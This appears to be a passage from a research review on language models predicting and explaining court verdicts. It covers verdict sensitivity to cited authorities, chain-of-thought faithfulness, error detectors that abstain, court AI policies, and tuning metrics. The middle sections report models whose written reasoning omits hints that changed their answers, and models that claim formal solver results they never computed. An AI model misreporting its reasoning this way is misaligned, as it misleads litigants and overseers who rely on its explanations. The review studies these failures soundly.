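Every model changed its verdict more often when the article changed than when only the wording did, so the article had some influence. But rewording alone changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, so some of the changes after a swap probably also reflect sensitivity to wording. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can change a model's output, and argues that faithfulness tests should not rely on single runs.

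The made-up article changed more verdicts than Article 3 did for both Qwen models, but this result is harder to interpret. It looks like sensitivity to any change in the prompt, but a state cannot violate an article that does not exist, so switching from "violation" to "no violation" may be the right response.

Even where the correct answers differ, an unchanged verdict can be an ordinary mistake. Suppose a model does take the article into account but answers each question correctly only with probability *a*, and its errors on the two questions are independent. Its verdict changes when both answers are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

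*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Qwen3-8B was right on 88.9% of the European cases it answered, so this formula gives 80%, but the model changed only 48.1% of its verdicts. For Llama-3.1-8B the formula gives 57%, close to the measured 53.3%. Both Qwen models fall about 20 points or more below the formula on the European and the Supreme Court cases, which is the best evidence in the study that their verdicts often did not follow the authority. On the contracts, the formula gives 51% to 64% and the models changed 50.0% to 66.7% of their verdicts, so ordinary mistakes can account for the whole shortfall there.

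This comparison is rough because the accuracy figures come from the original samples and cover only one of the two authorities. The samples are also small, with 30 cases in each condition and only 10 to 12 usable ones in the contract subset. For Qwen3-14B on the European cases, the 95% confidence interval around the 31.0% change rate runs from 13.8% to 48.3%. Sadhu and colleagues tested all 15 pairs of models on that task and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons.

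Changing the authority also changes the question, which remains a problem even when the cases are selected to have different correct answers. A model asked about Article 3 might answer "no violation" because courts rarely find torture, without applying the article to the facts. The test would count the resulting change in verdict as dependence on the authority.

CaseHOLD avoids this difficulty because the question stays the same and only the case name changes. Sadhu and colleagues found a name to replace in 24 of the 30 excerpts. Qwen3-8B changed none of its 18 usable answers, but with so few cases, this result is consistent with a true rate as high as 18%. A low rate on this task is not necessarily a fault, because if the excerpt already states the rule, a good lawyer would also choose the same holding whatever the case was called. To test whether the rule affects the answer, a researcher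 would have to change the rule in the excerpt and keep the name.

### When the verdict settles

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find the point in the written reasoning at which each model settled on its verdict. At the end of every sentence, they took the hidden state, the model's activations at that position, and passed it through the model's output layer. This gives a probability for each possible next token, as if the model had to answer at once. They compared the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" for the Supreme Court and contract tasks, and of the five answer numbers for CaseHOLD.

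The European task needed a less direct method because "VIOLATION" is several tokens long. This method took the 200 most probable next tokens, sorted them into words that suggest a violation and words that suggest no violation, and corrected the counts because one list matched more often than the other.

A sentence gets a label only if the leading answer scores at least 1.5 times as high as the runner-up. Otherwise it gets no label. If ℓᵢ is the label of sentence *i* and *n* is the last sentence, the commitment step is

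*t*\* = the smallest *i* such that ℓⱼ = ℓₙ for every *j* from *i* to *n*

Suppose the labels for six sentences are none, NO, YES, none, YES, YES. The commitment step is sentence 5, because the unlabelled fourth sentence breaks the run of YES labels. If the last sentence has no label, the step is undefined and the case is excluded from this analysis.

The 1.5 threshold is only a ratio between the probabilities of "YES" and "NO". If "YES" has a probability of 0.3% and "NO" 0.1%, the sentence counts as a confident "YES", even though the model would almost certainly continue with some other word. The correction on the European task moved the commitment step for Qwen3-8B in 8 of 30 cases.

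No model was found to settle on a verdict before it first named the authority. However, the models usually named the authority in their opening sentence, and the method takes its first reading only at the end of a sentence, so an earlier commitment would have been nearly impossible to detect. The result therefore does not show that the authority led to the verdict.

Sadhu and colleagues checked whether the authority's name appeared again at or after the commitment step. On the European cases, Qwen3-14B repeated it most often (70.0%) but changed the fewest verdicts after the swap. On the Supreme Court cases, Legal-Δ-14B never repeated it but changed 70.0% of its verdicts. So a reader cannot judge how much a verdict depends on an authority by how often the explanation repeats the authority's name. A model can also use an authority without repeating its name, so this count reveals little about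 the model's internal processing.

The method follows *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), which measures when a preference between answers becomes stable but does not claim to measure faithfulness. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from an open model that a model can fix its answer first and then write reasoning that is often locally sound but has no effect on the answer. However, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can sometimes read an answer from the activations before the model favours it. In its arithmetic experiments, the model's preference usually settled on the correct answer only near the end of the reasoning. Sadhu and colleagues did not test whether altering the activations changes the verdict, which would be necessary to establish that an early preference determines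 it.

### The dispute over written reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether step-by-step reasoning written before an answer, known as chain of thought, explains that answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that it does not unless someone has checked it. They set four criteria for a faithful explanation:

- Its steps affect the answer.
- The answer depends on those steps and not on some hidden reason.
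- It includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
- It follows proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or legal rules.

They treat the last criterion less strictly, because a model can reason badly and an accurate account of that reasoning would be bad too.

Much of the evidence that Barez and colleagues cite comes from tests with planted hints. Researchers add a suggested answer to the prompt, keep the cases in which the model switches to it, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In one such study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues attribute such omissions partly to the fact that these models run many processes in parallel, while a written explanation can present only one sequence of steps.

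They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, a central claim relied on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's computation. This was true of three of the 13 law and finance papers, a sample too small to say much about legal research.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) had already answered an earlier version of this argument in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, where they argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B on general reasoning questions, and the hint test classed at least 80% of cases as unfaithful for every model, task and type of hint. But when they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one. Some of the reasoning classed as unfaithful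 was therefore affecting the answer.

They measured this effect by separating two routes from the hint to the answer. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt *x* and reasoning *c*, and let the subscript *h* mark the versions produced with the hint:

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

In the bank's case, the hint might be a clerk's note that the appeal failed. To measure the indirect effect, a researcher would take the reasoning generated with the note and place it after the original prompt, which has no note. If "rejected" becomes more probable, part of the note's influence passed through the written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for every model and task when the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor.

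This is good evidence that written reasoning can influence an answer. It is less reassuring for a litigant, who would read an argument about pledges without learning that the model made it only because of a clerk's note. Barez and colleagues would call such reasoning causal but incomplete.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With 16 attempts, the chance that Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor at least once rose to nearly 90%, while the Llama models stayed below 50%. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata or in a visual pattern. Only 36% of the mentions reported by the checking model were real, and more attempts give such a checker more chances to report a false one. Repeated sampling also differs from normal use, in which a user normally sees one explanation.

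Newer open models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, with 56.9% for OLMo-3-7B-Think and 60.9% for the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano. Model size explained almost none of the variation. The overall rate depended on the method of counting, with one automatic classifier giving 69.7% and another 82.6%.

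Young also compared the models' working notes with the final text shown to the user. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the notes mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final texts did. A legal product that shows only the final explanation could therefore hide the most useful evidence.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something closer to what a lawyer needs, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Their 18 models answered yes-or-no questions, most of them about short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar profile, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

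gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.30. All 18 models had gains between 0.11 and 0.37. Their own explanations also helped more than those from other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and the smallest Qwen model had the highest rate.

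These results are compatible. Written reasoning often contains some information about what a model will do, but it also often omits something that changed the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that such reasoning can be useful once tested, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that it is always faithful. For court judgments, the prediction test seems the most relevant, but it would need pairs of appeals that differ in only one or two facts.

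When a model gives its verdict before its reasons, as in PredEx, the reasons may still correctly describe what caused the verdict. Researchers can test this only by changing the case or by checking how well the explanation predicts other verdicts.

### Reasons that do not entail the conclusion

An explanation can affect the verdict and still fail to justify it. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested whether contract text strictly entails a conclusion, meaning that the conclusion cannot be false if the text is true. By this standard, many inferences that lawyers accept do not follow from the text alone.

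One contract limits the use of confidential information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it. This does not entail that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the contract, because the contract might not state the purpose. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples from ContractNLI, they moved 71 from "entailed" to "neutral" and 18 from "contradicted" to "neutral".

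Models tend to supply the missing assumption without mentioning it. With a plain prompt, Llama-3.1-8B was right 55.9% of the time, not much better than the 48% it would have scored by always answering "neutral". It labelled nearly two-thirds of the neutral examples as entailed. A small model used to check entailment could therefore approve an explanation that omits a necessary step.

Wang and colleagues then had each model translate the contract and the conclusion into formal logic and report what a solver would return. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The researchers also ran a real solver on the same formulas. In 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, the model reported a definite result where the real solver returned "neutral". Excluding the formulas that failed to run lowers Qwen's figure to 28.6%. The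 output presented a formal calculation that the model had not carried out, which is a clear case of an unfaithful explanation.

All five models' own answers were more accurate than the solver's, because the solver had to work from faulty translations. Llama-3.1-8B's formulas still failed in 28.7% of cases after three rounds of repair. Disagreement with a solver is therefore a reason to inspect the argument, but it doesn't prove the conclusion wrong.

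Strict entailment is also too demanding a pass mark for court judgments. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the contract labels, and judges routinely rely on premises they do not state. Checking for entailment is more useful as a way to find those premises. For example, "The bank holds a pledge, so the appeal succeeds" follows only if a pledge ranks above the workers' and growers' claims and the High Court's order departed from that ranking. Wang and colleagues propose using a solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the conclusion, so that a lawyer can decide whether to accept them.

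## Detecting a wrong verdict from internal activations, and declining to answer

Repeated sampling cannot detect a wrong verdict that a model gives every time. If the model is open, researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing the verdict. Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, trained small classifiers to estimate from the activations whether a verdict is right. A system can then withhold or reverse the verdicts that such a classifier flags as wrong.

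### How the detector works

Santra and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B without any legal tuning. Their Indian data were 5,082 training cases and 1,517 test cases from ILDC. (They describe the task as predicting bail decisions, but Malik and colleagues built ILDC from Supreme Court cases of every kind.) The procedure has five steps:

1. The model reads a case with a known outcome and answers with one word, "Accept" or "Reject", at temperature 0.
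2. A program records the model's activations at the first generated token. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The program takes one of the two and averages it over the middle three or the last three layers. Llama has 32 layers.
3. The program compares the verdict with the court's decision and labels it right or wrong.
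4. A network with a single hidden layer of 256 units learns to predict that label from the activations. It trains on 60% of the training cases. Another 20% determine when training stops, and the last 20% are for evaluation.
5. On new cases, the detector assesses each verdict before the user sees it. If it predicts an error, the system either answers "not sure" (declining) or gives the opposite verdict (reversing).

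On the training cases kept for evaluation, the best detector for each model had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On European Court of Human Rights cases, where the answer was "Violation" or "No-Violation", the figures were 0.89 to 0.92.

AUROC does not show what happens to actual verdicts, so Santra and colleagues also report two rates:

gain = wrong verdicts flagged / all wrong verdicts

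cost = right verdicts flagged / all right verdicts

Coverage falls when the system declines, and also when the model writes something other than a permitted label.

### What happened to 1,517 appeals

Llama-3.1-8B alone was right on 54.84% of the Indian test cases. With a detector that used feed-forward activations from the last three layers, its accuracy rose to 84.52% when the system declined flagged cases, but it answered only 43.44% of them. Reversing the flagged verdicts gave 74.85% at full coverage. These percentages correspond to the following counts:

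| System | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 832 | 685 | 0 |
| Llama, declining | 557 | 102 | 858 |
| Llama, reversing | about 1,135 | about 382 | 0 |

Declining removed 583 errors and 275 correct verdicts. Nearly a third of the declined cases were therefore ones that Llama had got right, and about one in six or seven of the remaining verdicts was still wrong. (The reported cost of 34.14% implies 284 lost verdicts instead of 275, a small inconsistency in the paper that does not affect the conclusion.)

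Whether declining is better than reversing depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than having someone review the case. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), which tests whether models cite the wrong precedent when the right one is missing, weights a wrong citation *k* times as heavily as an unnecessary review. If we weight wrong verdicts the same way and count every declined appeal as one review, the total penalty is 102*k* + 858 for declining and 382*k* for reversing, so declining is better when *k* is above about 3. Demir knows of no measured value of *k* for legal research, but most litigants would consider a wrong verdict more than three times as bad as a lawyer having to read the file.

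The share of cases the system declined, 57%, depends on the detector's cut-off between "right" and "wrong". A stricter or looser cut-off would give a different balance between answering more cases and making fewer errors. In *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) describe the usual way to show this trade-off, which is to plot risk (the error rate among answered cases) against coverage (the share of cases answered) for every cut-off. Santra and colleagues report only one point on this curve for each detector. This makes their detectors hard to compare, because one that answers fewer cases should have higher accuracy even if it is no better at detecting wrong verdicts.

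The table gives results for all three models. The Indian rows use the detector from the Llama example, and the European rows use attention activations from the last three layers. (For Llama on the European cases, the paper prints identical figures for two other detectors, one of which is the detector from the Indian rows. This is probably a copying error.)

| Model and court | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when declining | Coverage when declining | Accuracy when reversing | Gain | Cost |
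|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, India | 54.8% | 84.5% | 43.4% | 74.9% | 85.3% | 34.1% |
| Mistral, India | 58.8% | 77.3% | 54.1% | 70.3% | 71.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen, India | 59.2% | 74.2% | 72.4% | 75.7% | 54.1% | 9.5% |
| Llama, Europe | 55.2% | 74.3% | 61.9% | 75.1% | 63.1% | 16.2% |
| Mistral, Europe | 61.3% | 81.5% | 48.8% | 69.4% | 76.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen, Europe | 54.1% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 73.1% | 64.8% | 21.1% |

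Every combination improved, but the European improvements look larger than they are. The court found a violation in 1,974 of the 2,998 test cases, so always answering "Violation" would be right 65.8% of the time. All three models scored below that on their own, and with reversing they scored between 4 and 9 percentage points above it.

Detection also depends on which layers the activations come from. When the detector for Qwen used feed-forward activations from the middle three layers, it flagged only 5.6% of the errors on the Indian cases, and reversing the flagged verdicts raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

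### Does it detect errors or predict outcomes?

Suppose a model rejects every appeal. Its verdict is right exactly when the court rejected the appeal, so a detector that predicts whether the verdict is right is predicting the court's decision. The detector's success therefore does not show that the activations contain any sign of uncertainty.

Santra and colleagues do not report how often each model answered "Accept", and the accuracy figures are consistent with a nearly constant answer. Llama could have got 832 of the 1,517 cases right while giving the same verdict in as many as 1,447.

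Untuned models give one-sided answers to other legal questions. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested models on whether French court decisions implicitly relied on a legal provision. SaulLM-7B, a model trained on legal text, answered "yes" 95% of the time. Its correlation with the right answers was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After supervised training on the task, it reached 0.47, the best result of any supervised model in the study. Its activations could evidently support much better answers than it first gave.

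Even when the verdicts vary, a system that reverses those its detector flags as wrong is still a supervised outcome classifier. It chooses between two answers, it learned from cases with known outcomes, and its final label is right exactly when the detector is right. The fair comparison is therefore with ordinary classifiers trained for the same task, not with the untuned model. Malik and colleagues tested several such classifiers in 2021 on the same 1,517 cases. The best ones split a judgment into chunks, encoded each chunk with XLNet or RoBERTa, both far smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, and combined the results with a second network.

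| System | Training cases with known outcomes | Accuracy at full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with detector, reversing | about 3,050, plus 1,016 to decide when to stop | 74.85% |
| Qwen with detector, reversing | the same | 75.74% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 5,082 | 72.95% |
| XLNet classifier | 5,082 | 75.06% |
| XLNet classifier | 32,305 | 77.78% |

The detectors did about as well as a classifier from five years earlier, and the rise from 55% to 75% is roughly what supervised training on ILDC achieves anyway. The method may still be a practical way to build a classifier, because the detectors needed somewhat fewer labelled cases and training a single small layer takes little compute.

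Classifiers can also decline to answer. Bhaskar, Gayen and colleagues (2024) built two versions of such a classifier in *Node Classification With Integrated Reject Option*. They started from the XLNet model of Malik and colleagues and added links between cases that cite each other, including 24,907 cases without a known outcome.

In one version, the researcher sets a penalty of *d* for declining and 1 for a wrong answer. An ideal classifier declines whenever its chance of being wrong is above *d*. With two outcomes, that chance never exceeds one half, so at *d* = 0.5 the classifier should answer nearly everything. The classifier in the experiment answered 99% of cases at this setting, with 79.9% accuracy. At *d* = 0.25, it answered 67% and was right on 87.2% of those.

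In the other version, the researcher sets the coverage, and a second output learns which cases to answer. The classifier's accuracy on the cases it answered was 81.9% at a target coverage of 90%, 90.6% at 70%, and 97.6% at 50%. At 50% coverage, it would make around 19 errors on about 758 test cases, whereas Llama with its detector made 102 errors on 659. The citation links give Bhaskar and colleagues' system an advantage, but the gap is very large, and a court that only wanted reliable labels would have little reason to prefer the detector.

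Bhaskar and colleagues also print two cases that suggest the classifier's confidence may depend on how a judgment is worded. It was confident and right about a man convicted of stealing a gold chain, after reading text that included the Supreme Court's statement that "we find it difficult to uphold the above view". It was unsure and wrong about an employee dismissed over a false report on damaged goods, although the court had written that it could not understand why the labour court found the dismissal unjustified. Both texts reveal the outcome, but the second is more convoluted. Two cases are weak evidence, but a system that declines to answer because of wording may decline legally easy cases and answer difficult ones.

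The drop in the detector's performance between the two sets of Indian cases is another reason for caution. If a detector's scores for right and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width, one with an AUROC of 0.95 can catch 85% of errors while flagging about 10% of correct verdicts. On the 1,517 test cases, the Llama detector caught 85% of errors but flagged 34% of correct verdicts. Santra and colleagues do not report an AUROC for the test cases, but it was probably well below 0.95.

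One possible reason is that courts rejected 62% of the training appeals but only half of the test appeals. A detector could learn that "Reject" is usually right and "Accept" usually wrong, which would help on the training cases but not on the test cases. This can't be the whole reason, because that rule would give an AUROC of only 0.62 on the training cases if the model chose its verdicts by coin toss. Flaws in the ILDC data, which the next section covers, may also have contributed.

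To show more clearly what the detector has learned, researchers could report its AUROC separately for "Accept" and "Reject" verdicts. They could also train an identical network on the same activations to predict the court's decision directly. If that network did equally well, the comparison would provide no evidence of a separate error signal. Researchers could also check whether the model's own probabilities for "Accept" and "Reject" identify errors as well as the detector does, since this requires no training.

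### The explanation is outside the test

The models in this experiment could write at most five tokens, so there was no explanation to assess. A verdict that passes the detector can still come with an invented statute or with reasons that support the other side. The detector also depends on the model writing its verdict first. If the model reasoned first, as in several experiments described earlier, the first token would come long before the verdict, and the team would have to record activations at a different point in the output.

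Reversing a flagged verdict creates a new problem when the system must also explain the verdict. Suppose Llama predicts that the Central Bank of India's appeal is rejected and gives as its reason that the order under appeal was only interim. The detector flags the verdict and the system changes it to "accepted", but the explanation still supports rejection, so the verdict and the reason now contradict each other. The system could have the model write a new explanation for "accepted", but the new verdict came from a small network reading activations, and the new reasons would have played no part in it. Declining to answer avoids both the contradiction and an explanation unrelated to how the verdict was reached.

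### Asking the model to decline

A simpler approach is to tell the model that it may decline. This can also be used with commercial models, whose activations are not available. But models often fail to decline when they should. Demir tested models on 5,314 questions in which they had to choose the holding, or legal rule, for which a US court cited a case. In 1,670 of these questions, he replaced the correct holding with one from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer. Six generative models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. The most cautious system, a "decision model" called Jev that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But it also declined 26.2% of the questions that had a correct holding, compared with less than 8% for every generative model.

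*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "unsure" option can lead models to decline questions they can answer. The activations in the middle layers still contained the correct answer, which was replaced only in the later layers. This gives some support for reading activations instead of relying on what the model writes.

Whether declining is right also depends on the material in the prompt. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested models on statute questions. Exaone-3.5-7.8B declined 16% of questions when it had no legal text to consult, which helped keep its error rate low. Declining was a failure when the prompt contained everything needed. The 14-billion-parameter HyperClovaX correctly declined only 43% of the time when the prompt left out something essential. Prompts built from Indian judgments usually contain much of the court's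 reasoning, so a model that often declined to answer them would probably be showing poor reading more than sensible caution.

Small models can get better at declining to answer. Demir fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 questions to match Jev's probabilities, without using the correct answers. The tuned model answered and declined much as Jev did, and its probabilities became well calibrated. Training took about 90 minutes on one graphics card. Nobody has reported the same experiment with court verdicts.

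### Other courts and languages

Santra and colleagues trained separate detectors for the Indian and the European cases and tested each on cases from the court it was trained on, so their results do not show whether a detector trained on Supreme Court appeals would work on, say, district court cases.

The closest evidence about courts comes from classifiers. Santosh and colleagues compared five pretrained language models on European human rights cases. InCaseLawBERT, which had trained on US and then Indian case law, classified outcomes less accurately than BERT, which had no special legal training. The three models whose training data included European human rights cases did better than both. Legal knowledge from one system can therefore be of little use in another, although the study did not test whether a detector transfers between systems. Larger models were more accurate but overconfident.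 Running the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off gave better confidence estimates.

Direct evidence exists for languages, though not from law. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly the same kind of detector on factual and exam questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, using four Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On questions about capital cities, the models' average accuracy was 58% lower in Hindi than in English and 64% lower in Bengali. The AUROC of detectors trained in the same language was only 10% lower in Hindi and 6% lower in Bengali. In every language, the detectors also did better than two methods based on repeated sampling.

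Detectors trained only on English did much worse in other languages. For detectors that used attention, the average AUROC on the capital-city questions fell from about 0.80 in English to about 0.55 in Hindi and Bengali, not far from guessing. Training on all the languages together raised the Hindi average to 0.68, compared with 0.70 for training on Hindi alone. Malik and colleagues limited ILDC to the Supreme Court partly because many lower-court documents are in regional languages. A detector for those courts would probably need labelled cases in each language.

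### Who decides the declined cases

Santra and colleagues suggest sending a declined case to a human legal expert. In the Llama example, that means 858 of 1,517 appeals. Five legal experts who predicted the outcomes of 56 ILDC cases for Malik and colleagues were right 94% of the time on average. If experts did equally well on the declined appeals, they would get about 807 right. Adding the 557 that Llama got right gives an accuracy of about 90%, compared with the 94% expected if experts read every case. The experts would read 43% fewer appeals, but there would be roughly 60 more errors. The number of extra errors could be higher if the declined appeals are also harder for people.

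The 102 wrong verdicts among the answered cases are the greater danger, because the detector did not flag them and a busy reader may not look at them again. Someone should review a random sample of the answered cases as well as the declined ones, at least to find out whether the detector still works.

In a court, a human has to decide every case. In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, an Indian state, issued a policy on AI for its district courts. According to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*, judges may not use AI tools to arrive at findings, reliefs, orders or judgments under any circumstances. Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025) adds that courts must log every use of AI, including how someone verified the output. Telangana Today's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025) reports that the ban extends to legal reasoning and that violations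 carry penalties. Read literally, the policy rules out even a suggested verdict checked by a correctness detector, however accurate the detector is. Gujarat's High Court has since adopted its own policy, which includes rules on human supervision and personal accountability, according to a summary by TaxGuru.

The European Union regulates such systems instead of banning them. Annex III of its AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. The Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and override its output, and its preamble states that a human must make the final decision. A model that predicts and explains judgments for a judge would very probably fall into this class, but the same model probably would not if a law firm used it to advise a client on whether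 to appeal.

These obligations do not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley law firm briefing, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It moved the start date for the systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

Under either set of rules, a system is not permitted to decide a case just because a detector has passed it. Where the rules permit assistance, a detector can help a judge or lawyer choose which suggestions to examine first, but they need its measured error rates on cases from the same court.

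## What instruction tuning changes, and what the scores miss

Instruction tuning, unlike a correctness detector, changes the language model itself. In the 2024 PredEx experiment by Nigam and colleagues, tuning made Llama-2-7B's explanations much more like the court's own text, but the accuracy of its verdicts stayed close to chance. This supports a narrower claim than the one they make, which is that tuning improves verdicts and explanations and reduces hallucinations.

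### More overlap with the court, hardly better verdicts

Nigam and colleagues tuned the model on only the last 1,000 words of each judgment. The table compares the tuned and untuned models on the PredEx test cases.

| Measure | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, verdict only | 57.3% | 51.8% |
| Accuracy, verdict with explanation | 50.3% | 52.2% |
| Macro F1, verdict with explanation | 0.38 | 0.50 |
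| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Expert rating, out of 5 | 3.06 | 2.84 |

The two-point gain in accuracy could easily be luck, because two systems guessing by coin toss would differ by at least that much about one time in eight. Macro F1 rose more, probably because the tuned model no longer gave nearly every case the same verdict. When the prompt asked for a verdict alone, the tuned model did worse than the untuned one. Some of that drop may come from the prompts, since the untuned model's prompt included two solved examples and the tuned model's included none.

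RoBERTa, a classifier with about a twentieth as many parameters, reached 78.2% after training on the same cases. It read each judgment in full, in overlapping chunks, but a model that read only the ends of the judgments should still have scored far above 52%.

The verdict is a tiny part of the training signal, about one four-hundredth of what the model learns to reproduce in a 400-token answer. This may contribute, but it can't be the main reason, because Nigam and colleagues also tuned a version on verdicts alone and it did no better.

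The training examples are a more likely cause. Nigam and colleagues list the court's decision among the training inputs, along with its reasoning when the task included an explanation. If that description is accurate, the model learned to copy the decision from the prompt, but the test cases had no decision to copy. It could still copy the reasoning. That would explain the near-random verdicts and high overlap. The description may be imprecise, but the dataset and code are public, so someone could check.

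### What ROUGE and BERTScore reward

ROUGE counts the word sequences that two texts share. For sequences of *n* words, precision is the fraction of the model's sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall is the fraction of the reference's sequences that also occur in the model's text. Researchers usually report the F1 of the two. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

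Suppose the reference correctly states the law as "the pledge prevails over the wage claim" and the model writes the opposite, "the wage claim prevails over the pledge". All seven words match, so ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1.0. Five of the six pairs of adjacent words match, so ROUGE-2 is 0.83. ROUGE-L is 4/7, or 0.57.

BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. If the reference has tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₘ and the model's text has tokens *y*ⱼ, then recall is

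R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, at most 1. Precision works the other way round, from the model's tokens to the reference. This gives credit for "lender" where the reference has "creditor". But each token needs only one good match, so the reversed sentence about the pledge would still score well.

In the bank's case, the tuned model copied the court's own paragraphs, which is the easiest way to score well on these measures. The averages suggest that it copied often. A model that writes its own sentences about a case shares many single words with the reference but far fewer pairs of adjacent words, so the ratio of ROUGE-2 to ROUGE-1 is a rough sign of copying. The ratio rose from 0.59 before tuning to 0.87 after.

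Two results in *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* help interpret that ratio. Two annotators re-marked the facts in 50 Indian judgments, a task in which they could only copy, and their ratios against the original annotations were 0.80 and 0.78. An 8-billion-parameter model that saw only the facts of each case, and so had no judicial reasoning to copy, scored 0.32. The tuned PredEx model's ratio is much closer to the annotators' ratios. Counting how much of each explanation appears word for word in the prompt would test for copying directly, but Nigam and colleagues do not report this.

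Copying may help a lawyer who wants the decisive paragraph of a long judgment. But a pending appeal has no such paragraph yet, so high overlap on PredEx gives little reason to expect good explanations for one.

### The rating scale and a swapped pair of averages

Nigam and colleagues also used expert ratings from 1 to 5. An explanation gets 1 if it is entirely wrong or irrelevant, 2 if it misunderstands the case, 3 if it is partly accurate but misses critical details, 4 if it is comparable to the expert's explanation, and 5 if it is completely accurate and possibly better than the expert's. The rater was a senior legal expert who had supervised the annotation and co-authored the paper.

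The paper gives both the average ratings and the number of explanations that received each score. These figures are consistent for the 50 PredEx cases but not for the 54 expert-annotated ILDC cases.

| Cases and model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average from these counts | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredEx, untuned | 2 | 11 | 22 | 12 | 3 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| PredEx, tuned | 5 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 1 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
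| ILDC, untuned | 0 | 9 | 22 | 21 | 2 | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| ILDC, tuned | 2 | 3 | 16 | 24 | 9 | 3.65 | 3.30 |

For the tuned model on ILDC, the average rating calculated from the counts is (2×1 + 3×2 + 16×3 + 24×4 + 9×5) / 54 = 197/54, or 3.65. The printed averages for the tuned and untuned models are the reverse of those calculated from the counts. Either the averages or the counts are in the wrong rows, and we can't tell which from the paper, so we don't know whether tuning raised or lowered the ILDC ratings. *NYAYAANUMANA and INLEGALLLAMA* reprints both the averages and the counts unchanged.

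The drop on PredEx is also uncertain. If we treat the two sets of ratings as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.6 to +0.2, so the results don't show that tuning made explanations either worse or better. Nigam and colleagues nevertheless write that the tuned model's explanations surpass those of legal professionals, citing a rating of 4. A 4 on their scale means "comparable", and only 14 of the 50 tuned explanations got a 4 or a 5.

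### Does tuning reduce hallucination?

Nigam and colleagues write that their tuning strategy "significantly reduces" hallucinations. Their evidence is a set of sample outputs, and only the bank's appeal has outputs from the same model before and after tuning. They report no hallucination rate for either version.

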